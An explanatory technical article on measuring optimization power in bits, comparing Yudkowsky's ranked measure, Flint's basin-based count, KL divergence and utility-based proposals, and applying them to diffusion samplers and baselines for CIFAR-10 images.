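# Measuring the optimization power of samplers whose target is a probability distribution

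## Counting optimization in bits, and how diffusion samplers work

Optimization power measures how strongly a process steers its surroundings toward particular outcomes. Its unit is the bit, as in information theory, and the usual calculation compares the size of the target the process hits with the size of the space it could have landed in. The idea developed in writing about intelligence and AI risk, where the process is typically a mind or a machine searching for the best outcome it can find.

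A diffusion sampler, the algorithm behind many current generators of images, audio and video, turns random noise into a finished sample by removing the noise a little at a time. It works well when its outputs, over many runs, follow the distribution of the training data. For example, dogs should appear about as often as they do in the data, and in about the same range of poses. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes the task as transforming a simple probability distribution into the distribution of the data. Since no single output is the right answer, it is not obvious what the "target" of such a process is, or how small it is.

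### Yudkowsky's measure

The standard count comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a baseline measure μ, which gives the probability of each outcome when no optimization is going on. Take the outcome x that actually occurred, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and add up their baseline probability. The optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that sum:

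OP(x) = −log₂ μ({y : y ranks at least as high as x})

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes, in which the process achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the baseline probability of doing at least as well is 1/4, and the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the baseline probability. An earlier Yudkowsky post, *Optimization*, notes that 20 bits is enough to hit a one-in-a-million target.

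The formula also works for continuous outcomes because it uses the probability of a range, not of a single point. In an example from the discussion of a *draft introduction to optimization*, the outcomes are real numbers from 0 to 1 under a uniform baseline, with smaller numbers ranking higher. Although each individual number has probability zero, an outcome of 0.01 scores 6.6 bits because the baseline probability of a number at or below it is 1/100, and only an outcome of exactly 0 scores infinity.

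Picking one of the eight outcomes at random scores about 1.09 bits on average, and a random draw on the continuum averages 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. A small positive score is therefore no sign of optimization. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly complained that the measure shares a weakness with p-values. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

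The measure also does not account for effort. An exhaustive search gets the highest possible score however long it takes, so Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for optimization that uses resources efficiently. Every score depends on μ, and *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what counts as a "random try", which is rarely clear outside toy examples.

### Flint's optimizing systems

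In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimization based on how a system moves rather than how improbable its final state is. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from anywhere in a broad set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations. The system must also still tend toward the same target set if something knocks it off course partway.

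A program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent fits the definition. It starts with an estimate, say 1.0, and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error (x² − 2)². If someone changes the estimate to 1.2 while the program is running, the program still finishes at 1.414. Billiard balls on a table do not fit the definition because, although they eventually come to rest, moving one ball mid-shot changes where they all stop, and they do not return to any particular arrangement.

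Flint grades such systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb, and how large. The definition also invites a count in bits:

bits = log₂ (size of the basin / size of the target set)

For the square-root program, if the basin is the estimates from 1 to 2 and the target is the estimates within one millionth of √2, the basin is 500,000 times as wide as the target, or about 18.9 bits. "Size" again depends on a choice of measure. Researchers who study the stability of physical systems face the same choice, and *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) measures the volume of a basin against a given probability distribution of initial conditions. When the basin is the whole space and the target set is "everything at least as good as x", the ratio of basin size to target size, in bits, equals Yudkowsky's measure.

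### Entropy and KL divergence

Both counts are logarithms of probabilities, which brings them close to the standard quantities of information theory. The entropy of a discrete distribution p is the average surprise of a draw from it:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (Stančević and Ambrogioni, 2025) explains bits using the game of Twenty Questions. A yes-or-no question removes at most one bit of uncertainty, and removes a full bit when it splits the remaining possibilities in half. So twenty perfect questions can single out one item among 2²⁰, a little over a million.

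For a continuous density the sum becomes an integral, and the result has the name differential entropy:

h(p) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

Unlike the entropy of a discrete distribution, differential entropy can be negative and depends on the units. A uniform density on an interval of width w has differential entropy log₂ w, so an interval of width 1/2 has an entropy of −1 bit. Restating a length in centimetres instead of metres adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The standard Gaussian γ, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, has a differential entropy of about 2.05 bits.

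The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(p‖μ) = ∫ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/μ(x)) dx

This is the average, over draws from p, of how much more probable the draw is under p than under μ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Changing units doesn't affect it, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor. It is infinite if p puts probability where μ has none. It is also not symmetric, and *Measuring Distribution Distances* (Fuge, 2025) covers the two directions as forward and reverse KL. For example, the divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is 0.53 bits, while the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.74 bits.

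### How a diffusion sampler works

The method starts by destroying data. Take a clean example x₀, such as an image in the form of a long list of pixel values, and add Gaussian noise in many small steps until nothing recognizable remains. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the steps become infinitely small and wrote the noising process as

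dx = f(x,t) dt + g(t) dw

Here f is a steady drift, g sets the strength of the noise, and dw is a tiny random Gaussian increment. In one common version, the drift shrinks the signal toward zero at the rate that keeps the variance at one. The noisy value at time t is then x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t z, where z is standard Gaussian noise and α_t² + σ_t² = 1. Halfway through, α might be 0.6 and σ 0.8. By the end of this forward process, which requires no learning, α is close to zero and the distribution of x_t is practically γ, whatever the data were.

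Running it backward does. Write p_t for the distribution of the noisy data at time t. The reverse process needs the score, which is the gradient of the log-density, ∇ log p_t(x). At each point the score is an arrow that gives the direction in which the noisy data become denser most quickly. For Gaussian noise it has a concrete meaning, since it equals

∇ log p_t(x_t) = −E(z | x_t) / σ_t

which is the average of all the noise vectors that could have produced x_t, with its sign reversed and rescaled by the noise level. To follow the score is to subtract the noise one would expect to find.

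Training uses this identity. Each training step takes a clean example, adds noise at a chosen level, and has a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy version. The loss is the squared error between the estimate and the added noise. The conditional average E(z | x_t) has the smallest average squared error, so a network that minimizes the loss perfectly yields the score without anyone computing the true score of the data. Even this network's noise estimates have some error, as Stančević and Ambrogioni stress, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one.

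*Perspectives on diffusion* (Dieleman, 2023) explains why the network has to learn this at many noise levels. With little noise, the estimates are poor where there is hardly any data, and adding a lot of noise makes them good but badly blurs the distribution they describe. A sampler therefore starts at high noise, where the score is easy to estimate, and works down.

Generation begins with a draw from γ and moves backward in time by one of two equations. The stochastic version is

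dx = (f − g² ∇ log p_t) dt + g dw̄

where dw̄ is fresh noise, injected at every step. The deterministic version, the probability flow equation, drops the noise and halves the score term:

dx = (f − ½ g² ∇ log p_t) dt

The deterministic sampler uses only half of the score term because the other half pulls the samples together exactly as much as fresh noise spreads them out, so removing the noise means removing that half too. Individual paths look quite different under the two equations, but the samples have the same distribution at every time t. In the deterministic case, all the randomness comes from the starting point, and starting points and outputs correspond one to one.

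These statements hold for a perfect score and infinitely small steps. Real samplers have neither, so their output distribution q differs somewhat from the target p, and two samplers that are equivalent in theory can differ noticeably in how far q is from p. Song and colleagues compared samplers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using FID, which measures the gap between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). For one type of noising process and 1,000 steps, the stochastic sampler's FID was 3.21 and the deterministic sampler's was 3.59. For another type, the figures were 4.79 and 15.41, and doubling the steps lowered the deterministic sampler's FID to 10.54.

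### A case where the count is zero

The problem already appears in one dimension. Let the target p be an even mixture of two Gaussians, centred at −2 and +2, each with standard deviation 0.5. The density has two peaks with very low density between them, and a perfect deterministic sampler has to map γ to p.

*Unified Continuous Generative Models* (2025) gives the deterministic equation for such a mixture in closed form. If the noising simply blends data and noise in straight proportion, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tz, the equation for these humps reduces to

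dx/dt = ( (t − 0.25(1 − t)) x − 2t tanh(2(1 − t)x / Σ_t) ) / Σ_t, with Σ_t = 0.25(1 − t)² + t²

The sampler runs it from t = 1 down to t = 0, which reverses all the motion. At the start the tanh term is zero and every point drifts toward the centre. As t falls, the tanh term gets close to +1 for points on the right and −1 for points on the left, and pushes each point outward toward the hump on its own side. A figure in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) shows paths splitting in the same way for a similar mixture.

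The same paper on continuous generative models also proves where each point ends up. The map from start to output is defined for every real number, is strictly increasing, and preserves percentiles, so a start at the 54th percentile of γ ends at the 54th percentile of p. Other noising schedules change the paths but not the endpoints. For the two humps, the map is as follows.

| Start, from N(0,1) | Output |
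|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 3.39 |

Negative starts mirror the positive ones. The map stretches the middle of the bell curve, spreading starts between −0.1 and 0.1 over outputs from −1.30 to 1.30.

Every real number is a possible start, so the basin is the entire line. The two-humped density is low in the valley and far out in the tails but nowhere zero, so every real number is also a possible output, and the target set is the entire line too. The ratio of basin to target is therefore 1 under any baseline distribution, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. (This sets aside whether a sampler recovers from perturbations as Flint's definition requires.) Yudkowsky's formula needs a ranking of outcomes, but when the goal is to reproduce p, there is no reason to rank one legitimate output above another. If all of them tie, the outcomes "at least as good" are again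 the whole line, and the score is 0 bits. The stochastic sampler also scores 0 bits, because adding fresh noise leaves the possible starts and outputs unchanged.

Yet the sampler has clearly changed the distribution. About 68% of the starting points lie between −1 and 1, but only 2.3% of the outputs do. Differential entropy doesn't reflect this change either, at least for these humps. Making each hump half as wide as the original bell curve lowers the entropy by one bit, and having two humps raises it by one bit. The entropies of γ and p are both about 2.05 bits and differ by less than a thousandth of a bit. The KL divergence does reflect the change, since KL(p‖γ) is about 2.34 bits.

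## From target sets to target distributions

KL(p‖μ) is nonzero for the two-humped sampler, but that alone doesn't make it a measure of optimization. Here p is the distribution of outcomes that a process produces, which for a perfect sampler is its target, and μ is a baseline already chosen, though choosing it is a separate problem. Two better arguments for KL divergence are that it equals the set-based count whenever the target is a set, and that the set-based count becomes KL divergence when the target is a set of long batches of outputs.

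### A target set as a special case

Suppose a process always lands in some set A, and within A is no more selective than the baseline. Then p(x) = μ(x)/μ(A) inside A and zero outside it. Every output is more probable under p than under μ by the same factor, 1/μ(A), so the average of the logarithm is simple:

KL(p‖μ) = −log₂ μ(A)

Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory* (2023) uses this identity as a step in a proof about rare events. If A is the set of outcomes at least as good as x, the right-hand side is Yudkowsky's measure. Yudkowsky's score for x is therefore the KL divergence of the baseline conditioned on doing at least as well as x from the unconditioned baseline.

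A process that always lands in A may also favour some parts of A over others. Write μ_A for the baseline restricted to A. The ratio p/μ is the product of p/μ_A and μ_A/μ, so for any p that stays inside A,

KL(p‖μ) = −log₂ μ(A) + KL(p‖μ_A)

The second term is never negative, so −log₂ μ(A) is the fewest bits with which any process can be sure of hitting A. Any further bits come from selecting among the outcomes in A. For example, if a process always produces the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, Yudkowsky's measure gives it 2 bits and KL divergence gives it 3. The extra bit comes from never producing the best outcome. Someone who just wants a good outcome would consider that bit wasted, but a sampler's task is to produce the acceptable outputs with the right frequencies.

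### Batches of outputs

A single output can't show whether a sampler follows its target. An output near +2 could come from a sampler that follows the two-humped target or from a broken one that never visits the left hump. A batch of 100 outputs is much more informative. About half should fall on each side of zero, and only about two should lie between −1 and 1, where Gaussian noise would put about 68. Any single output is possible under the target, but the batches that look right are a small part of all possible batches, so the set-based count can be applied to batches.

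Draw n outputs independently. Among all sets of batches that capture at least a share 1 − ε of what p produces, find the one with the smallest baseline probability, and call that probability β_n. A standard result on hypothesis testing, Stein's lemma, gives its size when n is large:

(1/n) log₂ (1/β_n) → KL(p‖μ)

So the smallest adequate target shrinks roughly as 2^(−n KL(p‖μ)), and the old count for the batch comes to about KL(p‖μ) bits per output.

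The proof in Polyanskiy and Wu uses the log-likelihood ratio of the batch,

L_n = log₂ (p(x₁)/μ(x₁)) + … + log₂ (p(x_n)/μ(x_n))

When the outputs come from p, each term averages KL(p‖μ), so by the law of large numbers L_n/n is close to KL(p‖μ) in almost every long batch. The target can then be the set of all batches in which L_n is above n(KL(p‖μ) − δ), for some small δ > 0. Nearly all long batches from p fall in this set. Each batch in the set is at least 2^(n(KL(p‖μ) − δ)) times as probable under p as under μ. Since the probabilities under p sum to at most one, the set's baseline probability is at most 2^(−n(KL(p‖μ) − δ)).

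No other set does much better. Any set that captures a fixed share of p's batches must include many batches with L_n below n(KL(p‖μ) + δ), and the baseline probability of those batches is at least 2^(−n(KL(p‖μ) + δ)) times their probability under p. The rate therefore doesn't depend on ε, and is the same whether the set must capture 99.9% of p's batches or only 0.1%.

The textbook turns the lemma into a rule of thumb for sample sizes, in which one divides the required bits by the KL divergence. Its example is an error probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, or about 133 bits. At 2.34 bits each, about 57 outputs of the two-humped sampler would be enough to rule out Gaussian noise at that level. (The rule ignores corrections that matter less and less as n grows.)

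Infinite values also make sense in these terms. If 1% of p's outputs are impossible under μ, then KL(p‖μ) is infinite. The set of 459-output batches that contain at least one such output has a probability of 99% under p and zero under the baseline μ.

### An example with eight outcomes

In the earlier example of eight equally likely outcomes, a process that produces two of them with probability 1/2 each has a KL divergence of 2 bits, which matches Yudkowsky's measure when those two tie for best. If the target instead gives four outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the other four zero, a natural ranking for Yudkowsky's measure is by p/μ, which is how many times as often the process produces an outcome as the baseline does. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, also in Polyanskiy and Wu, supports this choice. It implies that if one collects all outcomes with p/μ above some threshold, no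 other set with the same probability under p has a smaller probability under μ.

| Outcome | p | p/μ | log₂ (p/μ) | Baseline probability of ranking as high | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 2/8 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 (each) | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 (each) | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over p, the KL divergence is ½·2 + ¼·1 + ¼·0 = 1.25 bits, and the ranked score is ½·3 + ¼·2 + ¼·1 = 2.25 bits.

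The 1.25 can be derived by counting batches of n outputs. There are 2^(3n) possible batches. The entropy of p is 1.75 bits, so about 2^(1.75n) of them contain the outcomes in the proportions given by p, which is a fraction 2^(−1.25n) of the total. The ranked score is higher because it counts each appearance of outcome 1 as a hit on a target of size 1/8, even though the process produces that outcome only half the time.

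KL divergence from the baseline measures how far a sampler's outputs depart from the baseline, not how closely they match the target, so more bits do not mean a better sampler. A faulty sampler that produced outcome 1 every time would have a divergence of 3 bits, more than double the target distribution's 1.25 bits.

### The ranked score is never lower

In the table each ranked score is higher than the log-ratio beside it. This always holds when p/μ sets the ranking, and the proof takes a few lines. Write r(x) = p(x)/μ(x). Averaged over the baseline, r is at most 1, because multiplying by μ cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of probabilities under p. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches a level c with probability at most 1/c. Setting c = r(x) gives

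μ({y : r(y) ≥ r(x)}) ≤ 1/r(x)

The left-hand side is the baseline probability of ranking at least as high as x. Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

ranked score of x ≥ log₂ (p(x)/μ(x))

Averaging over draws from p turns the right-hand side into KL(p‖μ). The two averages are equal when p is the baseline restricted to a set, because r is then constant on the set.

The inequality can fail with other rankings. For example, if the process always produces the lowest-ranked of eight outcomes, the ranked score is 0 bits and the KL divergence is 3 bits.

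Statisticians know both quantities under other names. Rafi and Greenland call −log₂ of a p-value, measured in bits, an S-value. Yudkowsky's measure is an S-value for the hypothesis that no optimizer is present. The likelihood ratio p/μ is an e-value, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. The book also shows by Markov's inequality that the inverse of an e-value is a valid p-value, and calls the average logarithm of an e-value under the alternative hypothesis its "e-power". The e-power of p/μ is KL(p‖μ). The commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* who compared Yudkowsky's score to a p-value wanted to replace the tail area with the ratio of the actual event's probability without optimization to its probability with optimization. That ratio is μ(x)/p(x), and the average of its negative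 logarithm over p is also KL(p‖μ).

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) stress in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* that a likelihood ratio is an e-value only relative to the distribution under which it averages 1. In the eight-outcome example, p/μ averages 1 under μ but 2.75 under p, so the proof above depends on taking the average under the baseline. The inverse ratio μ/p averages at most 1 under p, so Markov's inequality applies to it as well. A draw from p therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being an output that is 1,024 times as probable under the baseline as under p.

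E-values from successive experiments can be multiplied, so their logarithms add, while *Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes p-values collected one after another as difficult to merge. For example, a process that does nothing, so that p = μ, has a KL divergence of zero however many outputs it produces. But under any continuous ranking without ties, its baseline probability of doing at least as well is uniform between 0 and 1. The ranked score therefore has an exponential distribution, like the S-values in *Tables, Graphs, and Computations from Rafi & Greenland (2020)*, and averages 1.44 bits. Scoring 100 of these outputs separately and adding the results gives about 144 bits of apparent optimization.

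Ranking by p/μ doesn't solve this problem. If p and μ are identical, all outcomes tie and the score is zero, but the slightest difference breaks the ties. For example, shifting a standard Gaussian to the right by 0.01 gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, yet the average ranked score jumps from 0 to 1.46 bits.

One fix, from a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is to subtract the average score a process would get if its own output distribution were the baseline. An idle process then gets zero, and under a continuous ranking the correction is always 1.44 bits. The corrected score still depends on the ranking, and it is negative for a process that reliably does badly.

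The gap between the ranked score and KL divergence also has an upper limit. Without ties, the baseline scores are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 nat. Raising that mean to m nats requires a KL divergence of at least m − 1 − ln m nats, and ties only increase this minimum. For a batch of 100 outputs from the eight-outcome target, the KL divergence is 125 bits, so the average ranked score of the whole batch is between 125 and 133 bits. That is 1.25 to 1.33 bits per output, compared with 2.25 when outputs are ranked singly. Ranking whole batches therefore removes nearly all of the 1-bit excess over KL divergence.

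### Desiderata for a measure that uses utility

KL divergence does not depend on anyone's preferences. A process that always produces the worst of eight outcomes gets the same 3 bits as one that always produces the best. In his original post, Yudkowsky suggested one way to use more than a ranking of outcomes. Given a plan's probable consequences and a utility function over outcomes, one could measure how improbably high the plan's expected utility is compared with all possible plans. This requires a baseline over plans as well.

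Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel approached the question from the other end in 2023 and wrote down what a utility-based measure should satisfy. Their measure is a function of the baseline μ, the achieved distribution p and the utility function u, over finitely many outcomes. They had six formal requirements:

1. The measure is continuous in all three inputs.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number changes nothing.
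3. Adding a constant to u changes nothing.
4. If p has the same expected utility as μ, the measure is zero.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher measure.
6. If p is a mixture of two distributions, its measure is the same mixture of their measures.

The second and third requirements exist because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. The sixth, called convex-linearity, holds exactly when the measure is an average of scores for individual outcomes. A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it not just be expected utility again.

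Their main result is that a measure meets the first six requirements if and only if it is the expected value, under p, of a shifted and rescaled copy of u whose average under the baseline is zero. An example is

(E_p u − E_μ u) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two fixed outcomes, with x₁ the better one. The argument is short. By the sixth requirement the measure is an average of outcome scores, and by the fifth those scores order all distributions exactly as u does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard foundation of expected utility, then implies that the scores are u up to a shift and a positive factor, and the fourth requirement fixes the shift.

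This falls a little short of an impossibility result, because the scaling factor could still depend on μ and u in some clever way. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard it as moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six requirements. The fifth requirement is also open to dispute. One reader pointed out that robbing someone and getting away with it may take more optimization than getting a menial job, even if the job pays more. The reply was that one may want to credit only useful optimization.

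Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over p, meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the rest. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a counterexample to the fifth with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Always getting the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the worst and the best has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also tried weighting outcomes by how much better they are than the worst one, but then adding an impossible, terrible outcome to the list can make the score arbitrarily low. John Wentworth's proposal treats utilities as code lengths, so its bits are just units of utility.

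KL(p‖μ) fails the fourth and fifth requirements because it ignores u. It also fails the sixth, which matters more for samplers. Always producing outcome 1 of eight takes 3 bits, and so does always producing outcome 2, but flipping a fair coin between them takes only 2, because one bit of the choice is left to chance. Fixed scores for individual outputs can't reproduce this, because an output's contribution, log₂ (p(x)/μ(x)), depends on how often the process produces it.

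### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. In this proposal KL divergence measures how much a process disturbs the world, whether or not the disturbance is useful, and optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an equally good result:

OP(μ, p, u) = the minimum of KL(μ‖p′) over all p′ with E_p′ u ≥ E_p u

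This covers the case where p improves on the baseline. If p is worse, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance of p that would raise expected utility to the baseline. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that the combined measure satisfies every formal requirement except convex-linearity.

KL(μ‖p′) puts the baseline first, the reverse of KL(p‖μ), and is infinite whenever p′ rules out an outcome that is possible under the baseline. For example, if the two best of eight outcomes have utility 1 and the rest have utility 0, a process that always lands on one of the two best has an expected utility of 1. Any p′ that matches this must rule out the other six outcomes, so the score is infinite. Swapping the arguments gives a minimum KL(p′‖μ) of 2 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's count.

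The swapped version has another advantage, which is that it corresponds to a probability. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the probability that n independent baseline draws have an average utility of at least c is no more than

2^(−n × minimum of KL(p′‖μ) over all p′ with E_p′ u ≥ c)

and that the exponent is exact in the limit of large n. The p′ that achieves the minimum is usually a tilted distribution, the baseline reweighted by the exponential of a multiple of u and normalized. This is close to Yudkowsky's original question, asked of a batch: how likely is it that n tries without optimization would do this well on average? Suppose half of the baseline's outcomes have utility 1 and half have 0, and the process averages 0.9. The minimum is 0.53 bits. For 100 draws the bound is then 53.1 bits, and the exact probability of averaging 0.9 or better is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, or 55.9 bits.

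Neither order works well for samplers, because every distribution with the same expected utility gets the same score. Suppose there are eight equally likely images, four sharp with utility 1 and four blurred with utility 0. Two samplers each produce a sharp image 90% of the time and spread the other 10% evenly over the blurred ones. They get the same score, even though the varied sampler uses all four sharp images equally often and the repetitive one always produces the same sharp image.

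| | Varied sampler | Repetitive sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0.74 bits | 0.74 bits |
| The same with arguments swapped | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| KL divergence from the baseline | 0.53 bits | 2.33 bits |

In Garrabrant's terms, the repetitive sampler's extra 1.8 bits are wasted effort because they don't increase expected utility. But if the aim was to produce all four sharp images equally often, those bits are the sampler's main fault, which the measure doesn't detect at all.

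A different utility function over images wouldn't help. Expected utility is an average over single outputs, so a sampler that varies its outputs can never score higher than one that always produces the best of them. The goal of matching a distribution therefore has to apply to the distribution as a whole.

Garrabrant's construction can accommodate such a goal because it needs only an ordering of distributions, which doesn't have to come from expected utility. If the goal is to match p exactly, no other distribution is as good as p, so the minimum is over a single candidate. The score is then KL(μ‖p) in Garrabrant's order, or KL(p‖μ) with the arguments swapped. For the two-humped target and a Gaussian baseline, these are 4.44 and 2.34 bits. The first is larger because Gaussian noise often lands between the humps, where the target has almost no probability.

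## The choice of baseline

The counts so far took the baseline μ as given. For the two-humped sampler, μ was γ, the noise the sampler starts from, and the count was 2.34 bits. If μ is instead a Gaussian four times as wide, the count is 1.47 bits. If μ is uniform on the interval from −4 to 4, the count is infinite, because about 3 in 100,000 outputs fall outside the interval, where μ has no probability. If μ is an earlier model that produces the same two humps but puts 90% of its outputs in the left one, the count is 0.74 bits, all of which comes from correcting the proportions.

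The spread is far larger for images. The table gives counts for a perfect sampler of CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs that Song and colleagues used to test their samplers.

| Baseline | What happens without optimization | Bits | When the count is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain volume, values from 0 to 1 | Undefined, since volume describes no process | At least 17,357 | The outputs fill no volume |
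| Plain volume, values from −1 to 1 | Undefined | At least 14,285 | The outputs fill no volume |
| Starting Gaussian γ | The sampler returns its starting noise | At least 18,357 | The outputs fill no volume |
| Uniform random pixels | A fair 256-sided die sets every value | 17,357 to 24,576 | Never |
| Natural images | Someone picks a photograph at random | 6.6, if 1% of photographs would fit | Some outputs are images that no camera could take |
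| Trusted base model | The base model runs unmodified | 0, if it already follows p | Later changes lead to outputs the base model can't produce |

### Uniform random pixels

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255 and takes 8 bits to write down, so the whole image takes 24,576 bits. Under uniform random pixels every image has the same probability, 2^(−24,576), and the divergence depends only on the entropy of the target:

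KL(p‖μ) = 24,576 − H(p)

Nobody knows the entropy of the photographs, but any model that predicts them puts a ceiling on it. A model that gives an image x the probability m(x) can code it in −log₂ m(x) bits. Averaged over p, the code length is H(p) + KL(p‖m), which is never less than H(p). If the average is b bits per value, H(p) is at most 3,072b, and therefore

KL(p‖μ) ≥ 3,072 × (8 − b)

If a model reaches b = 3 bits per value, the CIFAR-10 photographs lie at least 15,360 bits from uniform noise. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) lists 2.99 for the diffusion model of Song and colleagues, which gives 15,391 bits, and reports 2.35 for its own best model, which gives 17,357. The 2.35 figure was still the lowest in the comparison in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, October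 2025). In that paper's list of lossless compressors, the same model compresses images to 2.37 bits per value, which is 17,295 bits per image below the raw size.

The inequality is only a lower bound, and a poor code makes it useless. Switching from the 2.35 model to one with an architecture and training weights chosen for picture quality improved FID from 6.23 to 2.42 but raised the code length to 10.31 bits per value. Since 10.31 is more than 8, the bound became negative and ruled nothing out, even though the photographs and their true distance from noise had not changed.

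The bound also concerns the photographs themselves, so it applies to a sampler only if the sampler is perfect. An imperfect sampler has a count of 24,576 − H(q), which rises as its outputs become less varied. A sampler that memorized the 50,000 training images and replayed them at random would have an entropy of 15.6 bits and a count of 24,560.

The measured distance from random pixels also depends on resolution. Shen and colleagues report code lengths for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at three sizes. At 32 × 32 pixels, their code length of 3.01 bits per value means the data are at least 15,329 bits from random pixels. At 64 × 64, the code length is 2.91 bits per value and the bound is 62,546 bits. At 128 × 128, they are 2.59 and 265,912. The photographs show much the same things at every size. Most of the increase comes from the greater number of values, and some comes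 from neighbouring pixels being easier to predict from each other in a larger picture.

### Gaussian noise and plain volume

Gaussian noise is the obvious baseline for a diffusion sampler because the sampler produces it when the learned correction is switched off. But comparing this baseline directly with stored photographs gives infinity, because the photographs consist of whole numbers and a continuous density gives any particular list of numbers probability zero. Shen and colleagues describe the same problem in model training, where fitting a continuous density to discrete data can produce arbitrarily high likelihoods. The usual remedy, called dequantization, is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each whole number, which spreads each image over a small cube of positive volume.

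With that noise the count is finite. Suppose the values are then rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so that each of the 256 steps is 1/128 wide. The differential entropy of the photographs is then H(p) − 7 × 3,072 bits. The other ingredient is the average of −log₂ γ(x), which is at least 1.3257 bits per value and grows as values move away from mid-grey. Together with b = 2.35 this gives

KL(p‖γ) ≥ 3,072 × (1.3257 + 7 − 2.35) ≈ 18,357 bits

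Keeping the values in the valid range accounts for 1,692 bits of the total and has little to do with photographs. A Gaussian value lands between −1 and 1 with probability 0.683, so the chance that all 3,072 values do is 2^(−1,692). The total also depends on the width of the added noise. Halving the width would add about 3,072 bits, and the total goes to infinity as the width goes to zero.

The count can also be infinite for outputs that are continuous from the start. If a sampler produced only grey pictures, with red, green and blue exactly equal at every pixel, its outputs would lie on a surface with a third as many dimensions as the full space, which has zero volume and zero probability under γ. If the baseline is instead uniform random pixels stored as whole numbers, the count for the same restriction is 16,384 bits.

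Using plain volume to avoid choosing a baseline means setting μ(x) = 1 everywhere in the formula for KL divergence, which gives −h(p), the negative of the differential entropy. This is not a true KL divergence, because the whole space has infinite volume and so cannot be sampled uniformly.

The volume count also depends on the units, because differential entropy does. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 adds one bit per value, or 3,072 bits in total, to the differential entropy. This lowers the volume count from at least 17,357 bits to at least 14,285. On the original scale, where each step has width 1, the count is −H(p), which is between −7,219 bits and zero.

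Harmless-looking changes of representation have similar effects. The model that reached 2.35 bits per value first splits each image into coarse and fine detail. One version does this by replacing neighbouring values a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. This is a rotation with a reflection, so it preserves volume, and the density in the new coordinates equals the density of the image. Plain sums and differences would double the area for each pair. Using them once on the 1,536 pairs in an image would add 1,536 bits of differential entropy without changing any picture.

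The cancellation that protects KL divergence from a change of units works for any invertible map y = f(x), as long as p and μ are transformed together. Both densities are divided by the factor by which f stretches volume near x:

p_Y(y) = p(x) / |det f′(x)|, μ_Y(y) = μ(x) / |det f′(x)|

Pixels drawn uniformly at random from the range 0 to 1 therefore become uniform on −1 to 1, and the count is still at least 17,357.

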